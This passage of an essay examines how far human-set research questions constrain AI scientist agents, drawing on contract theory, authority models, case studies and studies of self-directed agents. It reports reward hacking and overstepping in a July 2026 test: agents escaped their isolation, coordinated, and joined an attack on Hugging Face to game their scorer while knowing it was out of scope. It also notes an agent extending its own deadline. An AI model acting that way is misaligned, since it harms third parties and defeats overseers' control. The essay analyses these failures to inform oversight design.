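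The example with 12 goals stipulates what Gallow doubts, that computing power opens up most of the goals and closes off none. A real laboratory might have to give up microscope time to get more computers, which would count against getting them if its goals need the microscope. Whether a resource is worth getting depends on the particular goals and what must be given up for it. More computing power probably does help with most questions in machine-learning research, but it may help with very few for a system that has to wait three days for bacteria to grow.

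A goal that requires more computing power also doesn't determine what the system will do. It could ask the laboratory, which might say yes. It could report that it can't answer the question within its budget. Or it could take the computing power without asking, which is the only dangerous option. The argument from instrumental goals explains why the system has a reason to get more computing power, but whether it respects a refusal depends on something else.

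### The predictions of 2023, now that agents finish long tasks

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI systems couldn't do until they wanted things. He guessed that Soares would name something like going to the moon, and would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster.

A commenter offered Soares's answer to a similar request, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine should do, and see whether it thinks of the indirect proposals researchers have come up with since, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Soares said this was only loosely a test of the relevant ability. It tests original thinking, and a model could pass it in one long answer without having to recover from an obstacle.

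Another commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The commenter was 85% confident that, if this happened, AIs could do it while remaining roughly as tool-like as GPT-4. Others replied that the whole disagreement was about the term "tool-like". Nobody in the thread had a measure for it, so even an excellent novel would not have settled the dispute. One of them thought that a good measure would take several scientific advances.

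Agents have since become much better at long tasks. The research agents of Zimmer and colleagues kept going through long runs when their experiments failed, so by Soares's definition they wanted to finish. But this only weakly supports his argument, because most of the argument follows from the definition, and Soares himself called his point almost tautological.

The agents' other behaviour fits Christiano's view better. They needed a written rule to stop them asking whether to continue, which a system that stubbornly steered towards its target would hardly have needed. They also took up whatever problem the researcher gave them and showed no sign of still pursuing the last one.

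Some of the most impressive recent work provides little evidence about the dispute. According to Constantin, Christiano told Patel that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month had helped change his view of how fast AI is progressing. A proof can take a very long time and go wrong in many ways, but the obstacles are mostly inside the problem, as they are in chess. A system could overcome all of them without learning to treat a person or a budget as an obstacle.

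The commenter who worried about reinforcement learning may have made the most useful prediction. By November 2026, Christiano wanted AI companies to stop improving two kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, until their security was better. If more of an agent's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, and less from programs that people write around the model, then reading its notes and rewriting its prompt give people less control than they did in 2023.

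A variant of the withdrawal test could measure how much control the prompt still gives the laboratory. Halfway through the project, the laboratory would replace the question about surviving cells with one about resistance genes, and record how much time and money the system continues to spend on the first question. It could then repeat the test with a first question the system had chosen itself, and see whether the system takes longer to abandon it.

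## How far a question set by people limits what follows

A system that drops its old research question as soon as somebody replaces it is under the control of whoever writes its prompt. But the new question may leave most of its conduct open. A question's **constraint** is the range of conduct it rules out. Asking why a few cells in a population of identical cells survive an antibiotic rules out work on galaxies and most other work on bacteria. It doesn't rule out throwing away another team's samples to make room in the freezer, because the extra room might help answer the question.

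A question set by people limits a system only by making some actions useless for answering it. It therefore doesn't constrain a system whose real goal is something else, and it doesn't rule out harmful actions that help answer the question.

### Why counting decisions is misleading

One way to measure constraint is to count decisions in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a laboratory picks one of 1,024 equally likely questions, which settles 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The system then makes 200 choices among four equally likely options each, which settles 400 bits. By this count, the laboratory settled about 2.4% of the bits, and its question hardly constrained the system.

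The figure of 400 bits is probably much too high, because a competent system doesn't choose at random. If it takes the obvious option 97% of the time, each choice settles only about 0.24 bits, and all 200 settle about 48 bits.

A worse problem is that bits measure how many possibilities a choice eliminates, not whether it matters. Picking one of four fonts for a graph eliminates as many possibilities as picking one of four ways to dispose of resistant bacteria. To judge how much a question matters, we have to look at what else would change if the question were different.

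Suppose a laboratory could assign question A or question B, and the system could carry out either one carefully or recklessly. These made-up scores show the scientific value of each project:

| Scientific value | Careful execution | Reckless execution |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 10 | 8 |
| Question B | 2 | 0 |

The scores average 5, and their variance, the average squared distance from 5, is 17. The average is 9 for question A and 1 for question B, each 4 away from 5, so the difference between the questions contributes 4², or 16, to the variance. The choice of question therefore explains 94% of the variance, even though it might be only one decision among hundreds.

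The same four projects also have side effects, such as damaged equipment or other people's lost work:

| Side effects | Careful execution | Reckless execution |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0 | 10 |
| Question B | 0 | 10 |

A question set by people can determine what an AI studies without limiting how it conducts the research. Damage averages 5 for both questions, so the choice of question explains none of the variance in damage. A laboratory that assigns the question therefore has almost complete control over how valuable the research is, but none over the damage.

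This depends on which questions are on the list. Suppose B were instead the question of how to make a virus spread more easily, and its side effects were 10 even with careful execution, because the answer itself is dangerous. The question would then explain a third of the variance in side effects, the style of execution another third, and the combination of the two the last third, since recklessness adds harm only when the question is safe. People who assign questions can therefore prevent harm from dangerous answers, but they need another way to prevent harm from reckless work.

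### What an assignment leaves out

Economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker gets for every action in every situation, but hardly any real contract does this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this work to the rewards that people design for AI systems. People writing a contract or reward can't think of everything that might happen, and covering every case they do think of may take too much effort. Some things can't go into a contract because nobody could check them afterwards. People may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

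Even a simple deal is incomplete. Somebody who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't expect to have to deliver them if a hurricane destroys the crop, though the agreement doesn't mention hurricanes.

Their main example is a robot that gets a reward for moving boxes across a room. It learns a route in an empty room, then somebody puts a vase in the way. Since its reward depends only on the boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but it has implied terms from law and custom. A worker who breaks the vase might have to pay for it, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

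Adding a rule against breaking things wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those people, in which case they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think a system has to be able to work out what the norms around it require, as the worker does, and they don't want designers to write a particular community's norms into it.

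A research question, like an incomplete contract, leaves most of its terms unstated. The bacteria question doesn't cover freezers, passwords, or what to do if there is no answer to find. A postdoctoral researcher would fill in most of this without thinking. Today's language models have read far more about laboratory etiquette than any postdoc, so they can probably fill in much of it too. The worker in the example also has reasons to respect the unstated terms, but knowing those terms doesn't give a system a reason to follow them.

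Strong rewards for an answer can make gaps in a question more dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom that a fixed salary can be better than performance pay when workers have one task that is easy to measure and another that isn't. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may lead them to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. An AI scientist rewarded only for answering its question has a similar incentive to neglect everything else, including honesty about a question it can't answer.

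### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

People can also have the right to choose a question without controlling the choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes **formal authority**, the right to decide, from **real authority**, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about the available projects could overrule a well-informed subordinate, but approves whatever the subordinate recommends for fear of picking something worse.

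In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. One of the pairs they have in mind is a thesis adviser and a student, which is close to a laboratory and its AI scientist. Let *p* be the chance that the person finds out and *s* the chance that the system does. The person's favourite project is worth *B* to the person, and the system's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. If the person keeps the right to decide, the expected value is

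$$pB+(1-p)\,s\,\alpha B$$

because an informed person picks the best project, and an uninformed person approves the system's suggestion if it has one. If the system has the right to decide, the expected value is

$$s\,\alpha B+(1-s)\,pB$$

Both formulas leave out the cost of finding out. If *p* and *s* are the same under both arrangements, subtracting the second formula from the first gives what the right to decide is worth to the person:

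$$p\,s\,(1-\alpha)\,B$$

If a biologist has time to study 20 of the 200 projects that a system proposes in a year, *p* is 0.1. With *s* at 0.9, α at 0.8 and *B* at 100 points, the system has real authority over 81% of the decisions, and the biologist's right to choose is worth only 1.8 points per project. If the biologist understood 90% of the projects, it would be worth 16.2 points.

"A person chose the question" can describe very different arrangements. If the system submits a ranked list of ten research questions and a busy biologist approves the top one, the system has effectively chosen the question and the biologist's choice is only formal. The choice is the biologist's own if they have worked on resistance for twenty years and pick the seventh. Anyone comparing human-chosen with system-chosen questions has to record who wrote the list and how well the person understood it.

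Aghion and Tirole also show that subordinates gain real authority when their boss has more of them to oversee or when decisions are urgent. A boss with more subordinates learns less about what each one is doing, and urgency leaves the boss less time to review decisions before approving them. Both problems will grow as laboratories run more AI scientists and run them faster.

An uninformed person may still be able to guard against harmful projects. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would harm the boss. If the subordinate can provide evidence the boss can check, the boss can refuse to approve anything until that evidence rules out the harmful project. Likewise, a laboratory that can't tell which of ten questions is most promising can still demand proof that none of the experiments involves making bacteria more resistant.

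### Limits on means, budget and permissions

People can also limit what a system does without relying on the question. The main ways of doing this rule out different things:

| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Work that doesn't help answer it | Any means that helps | The system pursues something else |
| Rule about means | The actions it names | Harmful actions nobody thought of | The system breaks the rule |
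| Budget | Anything that costs too much | Cheap harmful actions | The system gets resources elsewhere |
| Permissions | Actions that need access it lacks | Misuse of the access it has | The barrier has a fault |
| Checkpoint | Going on without approval | Everything before the checkpoint | A person approves without understanding |

Budgets and permissions don't depend on what the system is trying to do. In the example with questions A and B, suppose the worst side effects come from deleting other teams' files. Removing the system's access to those files would make reckless execution less harmful for both questions, and would do the same for a question the system had chosen itself.

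A budget limits how much work a model does much more than what kind of work it does. For example, Anthropic had its Claude models design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that in one mode the models had a long prompt, internet access and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. The targets and computing budget were fixed, but according to the company, Claude itself made the important scientific decision of where on each target the binder should attach.

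The best limit depends partly on when people can recognise a bad project. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who already knows that a project would be harmful should exclude it from the start. If the harm becomes clear only later, the boss needs a veto. For an AI scientist, this suggests using permissions to rule out known dangers and checkpoints to catch those that emerge during the work.

A laboratory is less likely to cancel a project at a late checkpoint than at an early one because cancelling late wastes more money. If cancelling a half-finished project wastes $50,000, the laboratory will let it continue when the alternative is only $30,000 better. A checkpoint before the system orders materials or contacts anyone outside the laboratory would avoid most of that cost.

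### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In about 88 hours, about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that it can. This looks like a clear example of people setting a question and AI doing the rest. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* says the agents worked "largely autonomously".

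But people did much more than set the question. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's staff started agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and on some easier problems. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the fluid always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can blow up. The company gave different versions to different groups of agents. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and the company monitored and isolated them.

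After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about the Euler equations for frictionless fluid. This surprised the staff and convinced them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. The staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

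The staff decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of something the agents had discovered, so both had a part in choosing the problem. Most of the human guidance came in later prompts, not in the original problem statement. Those prompts also drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so counting them as purely human would exaggerate the human guidance.

It is disputed whether OpenAI's effort benefited from other people's unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been attacking the Euler equations by adding a smooth outside force to the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports Buckmaster's claim that almost nobody else was using this approach and that OpenAI took it up after hearing of the pair's progress. He had also put drafts into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort,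 but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it also said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months couldn't have influenced the system.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to the pair's, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that its Euler proof used a totally different one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had developed the basic method earlier, and by 2023 had used it on a version of the Euler equations. The agents could have found that work in their copy of the internet, so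 the similarity doesn't show that anything leaked.

The proof is also an example of a question that ruled out less than people expected. Most experts were thinking of a fluid with no outside force, but Version C allows one, and the agents' proof depends on it. In September 2026, the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the prize problem was settled but that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". Three other mathematicians had just shown that the agents' method can never work without a very contrived force.

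The mathematician Charles Fefferman put version C into the official problem in 2000, and OpenAI's staff suggested it to some of the agents. Howlett writes that the AI in a sense found and exploited a loophole, but these agents stayed entirely within the question they were given, which was looser than many mathematicians had in mind. If experts can leave such a gap in one of the most carefully stated problems in mathematics, a laboratory will leave bigger ones when it gives an AI a one-sentence question about bacteria.

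### The enzyme search

Anthropic's enzyme search raises the same issue, though fewer details are public. In September 2026, the company announced that AI agents at its biology laboratory had come across a strange DNA pattern in viral genomes. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found what seemed to be a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

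People launched the search and presumably chose the databases, but it is disputed how much more they specified. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university, as calling it "essentially the same finding". Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

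How much this matters depends on what the guidance contained. Suppose the enzyme is in one of 1,024 equally promising places in the databases, so that finding it takes 10 bits of information. A person who tells the agents which four places to examine has supplied 8 of those bits, though the agents may still do nearly all of the work. If people said only "look for something unusual in viral DNA", they set a research area and the agents chose the research question. If people described the kind of enzyme they expected, they chose the question and perhaps much of the hypothesis.

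Neither the proof nor the enzyme search can show how well a question alone constrains a system. People kept giving guidance during the Navier–Stokes effort, and they may have given a lot of it in the enzyme search. OpenAI's agents also worked under isolation and monitoring, which could explain any good behavior.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They took up the question of how an automated scorer judged their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to answer that question.

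The best public account of their reasons is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the three say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

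People who think long execution already makes a system an agent can point out that nobody asked these agents to choose a research question. Each had an assigned task and kept looking for a way to succeed. Learning about the scorer was an instrumental goal, since it could help an agent pass. Wijk and colleagues also describe one of the tested models, an internal one, as highly persistent, which fits this view. On this reading, execution was enough to produce the attack, and human control over the choice of task did nothing to prevent it.

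This explains how the agents could get so far from their assignments, but not why they continued once they believed their tasks were impossible. An agent whose only goal was to complete its task could only have reported the problem. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents were very confident that their task was impossible, and that they seem to have cared more about tricking the scorer than finding legitimate solutions. Getting a high score had apparently replaced completing the task as their goal. Both goals lead to much the same behaviour when a task can be completed, so the difference might have stayed hidden without the mistake in the tasks.

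Some behaviour doesn't fit a simple desire for a high score either. Agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents who joined the attack expected it to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Perhaps they wanted the whole group to pass, or just tended to cooperate with whoever asked.

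One could also say that the agents had in effect chosen a new research question: how the scorer worked. They shared results and divided up the work, as a research community would. On this reading, the incident might support the view that choosing questions is the decisive step, because the trouble began when the agents replaced the question people had given them.

But the new question seems to have been a derived one, which the agents pursued because the answer would help them and others pass. By the morning of July 12, activity connected with the attack had dropped a lot. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to many agents' runs ending and partly to the lack of results that would help trick the scorers. If the agents had been interested in Hugging Face for its own sake, failing to find such results shouldn't have put them off. This evidence is weaker than a proper withdrawal test, because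 nobody told the agents that scores no longer mattered.

The most plausible explanation is that the agents had come to treat the score as the goal and pursued it persistently. They did choose which sub-questions to investigate, but any system that carries out a long project has to do that. They were never allowed to choose the research question itself, so forbidding it would have changed nothing.

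Two of the other limits also failed. A fault in the isolation gave the agents an unintended way to cooperate. The implied terms of the assignment didn't hold them back either. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical and joined anyway. The agents apparently had the ability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped to build, to work out what the surrounding norms require, but they lacked a strong enough reason to comply.

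We can't conclude from this test that assigned tasks usually have this effect. The test included tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that communicated were probably no more than about 6% of the total. But many of the others may have had tasks they could complete, so we can't tell whether they would have behaved better in the same position.

Assigning the task may even have made cheating more likely. A system that chooses its own questions can drop an impossible one and try another, but these agents could not choose their tasks. People who set the questions can offer a similar alternative by accepting a well-supported "this can't be done" as a successful result. That would remove one reason to cheat, though a system that optimizes only for its score might then give up on difficult questions and call them impossible.

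## What AI systems ask when the question is left to them

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded what AI systems investigate when they can choose the question themselves. Fujimura's is the most useful because it reports every run and counts the questions the system rejected as well as the ones it chose.

### How Fujimura's system chooses

A run involves one person and four AI agents. The person approves the instructions and opens a command window on a laptop. A management agent starts the run, restarts it after interruptions and passes on the review, but gives no advice about the research. The research agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, chooses the question, does the study and writes the paper. A critic, built on another OpenAI model, comments once on the research agent's five best candidates. A reviewer built on an Anthropic model reruns the study and criticises the draft, which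 the research agent then revises.

The research agent follows a written procedure to choose its question:

1. It writes down the first three questions that come to mind. These count as obvious, so they can score at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and looks for people outside computer science who could now settle something they couldn't settle before. It writes at least twelve more questions this way.
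3. It puts every question through six checks. For example, public data must exist to check any judgements the AI makes, and different answers must lead somebody to different decisions.
4. It scores the candidates from 1 to 5 on seven qualities and sends the top five to the critic.
5. It picks the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

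A person therefore wrote most of the selection criterion. But the research agent assigns the scores and nothing enforces them, so it decides what counts as high impact.

### How much one or two sentences matter

Fujimura arrived at this procedure over 13 development runs, changing the instructions from one version to the next. These six show how the subjects moved:

| Run | What the instructions said about the area | What the candidates were about | What the agent chose to study |
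|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | A variant of the birthday problem |
| 4 | Computer science, with problems of the AI era welcome | AI or tools for AI agents (9 of 16) | Unnoticed errors in the tools coding agents use to edit files |
| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | How AI models behave, or how research works (16 of 19) | Whether AI agents check results less when they support the hypothesis |
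| 10 | Computer science, for readers who work in the field | Computer systems (9 of 15) | Savings from storing intermediate results |
| 11 | No field, but a hint about societal problems | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water |
| 13 | The same hint, starting from new technologies | Societal problems (15 of 15) | Machine translation of Japan's new weather warnings |

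In the first run, the agent was given no research area and no procedure for choosing a question. It thought of two questions, chose a small probability problem about how likely people are to share a birthday when some birthdays are more common than others, and finished in about 12 of its 180 minutes. An agent with a strong drive to make discoveries would presumably have used some of the remaining time. But this was only one run, and an agent given more guidance on what to look for might have worked longer.

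In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions limited the run's resources in the same ways, and Fujimura thinks the agent took its topics from these working conditions. That seems likelier than the agent wanting more storage, because it wrote a paper about caching and made no reported attempt to get more storage for itself.

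The next version dropped computer science and invited the agent to study or help solve societal problems using open data. Fourteen of the 15 candidates were about such problems, and none matched a candidate from the previous two runs. All three runs used the same model. The two earlier runs had nearly the same area and shared seven candidates, even though neither had access to the other.

The added sentence may not fully explain the change. That version also named new readers and included an instruction not to take topics from the agent's resource limits. Fujimura never removed the field without adding the hint, and in other runs the model changed as well. None of these comparisons was controlled, and Fujimura personally sorted the candidates into subjects. Still, the jump from no societal candidates to 14 is hard to attribute to chance, because the same model had just repeated about half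 its list.

### The five counted runs

Fujimura then stopped changing the instructions and counted the results of five runs. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment and none about AI. The instructions pointed towards society, so this is mostly evidence that the agents followed them.

More surprisingly, four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data, yearly "embeddings", which are numerical summaries an AI model makes of each patch of land. The agents asked whether these could help detect changes in tree cover, track the variety of Swiss crops, find small wetlands, and match wetlands with similar water patterns. The fifth study examined how much can be learned from published weather forecasts about the chance that several places get too hot at once.

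Fujimura attributes the focus on satellites to the procedure, which requires a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against. Few technologies qualify. One agent's second-highest-scoring question was whether software for separating sounds preserves faint bird calls, but the agent couldn't get the software, so it dropped the question, as the procedure required. The model may also contribute to the pattern, but all five runs used the same one, so they provide no way to measure its effect.

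The agents didn't push against their limits much either. They made no requests for permission in any of the five runs. In three runs, the research agent extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds because it mistook an old restart message for a new one after software shortened its conversation history. In one of those runs, it noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension.

Fujimura had planned to count five runs made after a pilot, but after seeing the results of the pilot and three later runs, changed the plan to count the pilot and leave out the last of the five. The other four counted runs, which Fujimura had registered in advance, all produced finished papers, so the change makes little difference to the claim that the system can complete a study. Five runs are a small sample, though, for conclusions about which topics it tends to choose.

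Each run started without memories of the others, so no research interest could carry over as a plan. The same satellite data still came up repeatedly, as one would expect if fresh copies of a model, given the same criterion, tend towards the same questions.

### Agents with no task at all

Fujimura's agents always had to produce a paper. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed even that requirement, telling agents built on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents could save notes and message a human operator, and what they wrote at the end of each cycle became their input for the next. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

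In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent, built on OpenAI's o3, began with how ants find routes and invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warnings. It then wrote a program to test the algorithm and spent the last cycle looking for bugs. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One of them incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the agents philosophised about their own nature.

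The outcome depended a lot on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's two models produced projects, all three with Claude Opus 4.1 focused on the model's own nature, and Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider attributes these patterns to training data and the models' design, and doubts that they show real self-awareness.

However, the instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. This put some pressure on the agent to find something to do, even if it would rather have done nothing. Szeider also set the randomness of the models' answers low, which tends to make repeated runs similar, although Grok's runs varied even with the setting at zero.

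Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let a much smaller model set its own tasks over many runs. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in its training data. It explored the surrounding files only when the prompt encouraged it to. It often repeated a task because it had not recorded that the task was done. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it produced them in the next run, then returned to its earlier kinds of task because it had not saved the request.

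So the small model had lasting habits but hardly any lasting plans. The stronger models in Szeider's study could continue a project for ten cycles, using their own notes to keep track of it.

### Choosing a direction within a question people set

In other systems, people set the main question and the agents choose which part of it to pursue. This choice is narrower than the one Fujimura's agents had, but it gives more evidence about persistence.

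In the Station, Du and Chung's simulated scientific community, six agents work on a question such as whether a certain kind of game-playing AI forms plans. Each agent stays for at most 150 of the 300 rounds. A successor can inherit its name and private notes, so a line of research can continue after the agent that began it has left.

The agents had no score to maximise, so each judged for itself which directions were scientifically valuable. But people shaped that judgement by requiring agents to explain in every proposal why a serious human researcher would care about it. A supervising agent then held the proposing agent to that direction for at least 60 rounds, and every 50 rounds the agents had to criticise their own work as an outside expert would.

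When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the self-criticism on one task, the average project fell from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds, so most of the agents' persistence didn't depend on anybody enforcing it. But the agents recovered 57.9% of a published paper's findings instead of 75.8%, and tended to collect more observations of the same kind when they should have built on the ones they had.

The agents also preferred questions that were easy to investigate, which Du and Chung call the streetlight effect. When the task was to explain how neural networks represent the past, the agents often tried to make the networks remember better instead, which gave them a number to improve. Nobody had told them to maximise that number, so the criterion seems to have come from the agents, perhaps because so much of a model's training consists of improving scores.

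*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* tests more directly where a criterion comes from. The team ran the same research loop twice to study how to train a four-legged robot to cross rooms with more obstacles than it had met in training. In one run, the agents consulted a stored record of one researcher's taste whenever they had to choose a direction. In the other, they decided for themselves from a written brief.

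The researcher's record lists four places to look for improvements: the data, the assumptions built into the model, the training objective, and adjustments made after training. Agents with the record tried all four, while agents without it ran 34 experiments and never tried an adjustment after training. One such adjustment, a filter that changes the robot's speed when it is heading for a collision, gave the highest score in the study, a weighted success rate of 92.4%. The best result from training alone, 91.0%, came from the agents without the record.

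The record also helped agents apply lessons from one line of research to another. A failure in one line changed the design of another within a day. In the version without the record, agents in about seven lines separately discovered that the expert they were training the robot to imitate never stepped sideways before one of them acted on it. A different researcher ran each version, so some of these differences may come from the people. The written brief also contained much of the same researcher's taste, so neither version shows what the agents would have chosen without it.

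Agents in both versions stuck to rules that made their results look worse. Before each experiment, they had to state what would count as failure. In one line without the taste record, the agent reported a 2.6-point improvement as a failure because it had set the threshold at 3. An agent that cared only about a high score would have had a reason to lower the threshold.

The yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden uses a much simpler criterion. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searched about 60,000 known facts about baker's yeast for patterns and compared the patterns with measurements of amino acids in the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, each weighted by how strongly a pattern was associated with the level of an amino acid. The system picked the hypotheses with the greatest weight,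 and robots tested them. One was that extra arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine, which turned out to be right.

The system also followed up one of its results. After an experiment with formic acid, it ranked the substances in the cells by how well they predicted growth. It tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, and found that it partly protected the yeast from the acid. In another case, it checked a new hypothesis against data it already had and could lower its priority without doing an experiment.

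Here an earlier result determined the next hypothesis, but the system didn't need any interest in formic acid to form it. The same calculation would have produced a follow-up on any other stressor. People had also fixed the form of the hypotheses it chose among, and choosing a hypothesis is more specific than choosing a research question. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, quotes Ross King, the study's senior author, as saying that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities".

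### Choosing badly and choosing arbitrarily

These systems aren't especially good at choosing research questions. A researcher who had studied the Station's planning question rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the published findings and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers on language processing, propose five small experiments at a time and rank them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. The top-ranked experiments were better than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than whichever experiment the model wrote down first.

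Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, improved a research agent's results by adding a component that compares 15 candidate programs and picks the most promising one to run. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the component could run small trials first. The component only predicts which program will best meet the standard set by the task.

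A system can exercise agency even by picking a dull research question, just as a weak chess player still chooses every move. Skill affects how much a system achieves with its freedom, and probably how much harm it could do.

A system that picks whichever question comes first on the list is choosing arbitrarily, without comparing the questions. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested for this with eight models and 80 pairs of possible next steps for a research project. The project's own researchers had recommended one step in each pair, and the other came from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders.

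The models changed their answer in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs when the order of the two options was switched, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Whichever order they saw, they picked the researchers' option in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and the other option in 15.0% to 36.2%. Human participants in a small pilot picked the other option 39% of the time, so disagreeing with the researchers isn't necessarily a mistake.

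Most of the disagreements also persisted when Trehan and Chopra reworded the prompt. They tried four other versions, and the models kept on average between 67% and 81% of their consistent disagreements, depending on the version. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least half the models consistently picked the option that the researchers hadn't recommended. The models seem to have some preferences that didn't come from the prompt.

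### Instructions, habits and goals

In all these studies, people told the system to choose, and in most they also told it what to look for. Following instructions can explain much of what the systems chose. Fujimura's agents switched from caches to drinking water when the instructions changed, and gave up on bird calls when the rules required it.

The part that instructions don't explain looks more like a habit than a goal. Fujimura's last two development runs, 12 and 13, had the same area setting and instructions written in Japanese, but used different models. In run 13, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used Japanese institutions and data in 14 of 15 candidates. In run 12, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol used them in none. Other parts of the instructions had also changed between the runs, so the models may not explain all of the difference. Even if they do, a habit can show up in everything someone does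 without being an aim, just as people with a French accent have it in every sentence but don't look for more chances to use it.

An experiment could distinguish a default from a goal by giving Claude a reason to stop using Japanese data. Researchers could offer it better data from another country, or cut its budget by a fifth if it uses the Japanese data. If Claude switches, the preference was only a default. If it keeps using the Japanese data and also looks for ways to avoid the penalty, it has something closer to a goal. None of these studies ran such a test or withdrew the assignment to see whether the system would continue with its question.

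These studies give fairly weak support to the view that choosing questions is the decisive step. The agents made real choices, sometimes by standards of their own, but the studies report no agent trying to get more resources for future research or refusing to finish. The evidence against the view is also weak, because an agent with a wider ambition would have had few chances to show it. The projects were harmless and mostly short, and the researchers were interested in how good the science was.

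### Systems trained to choose
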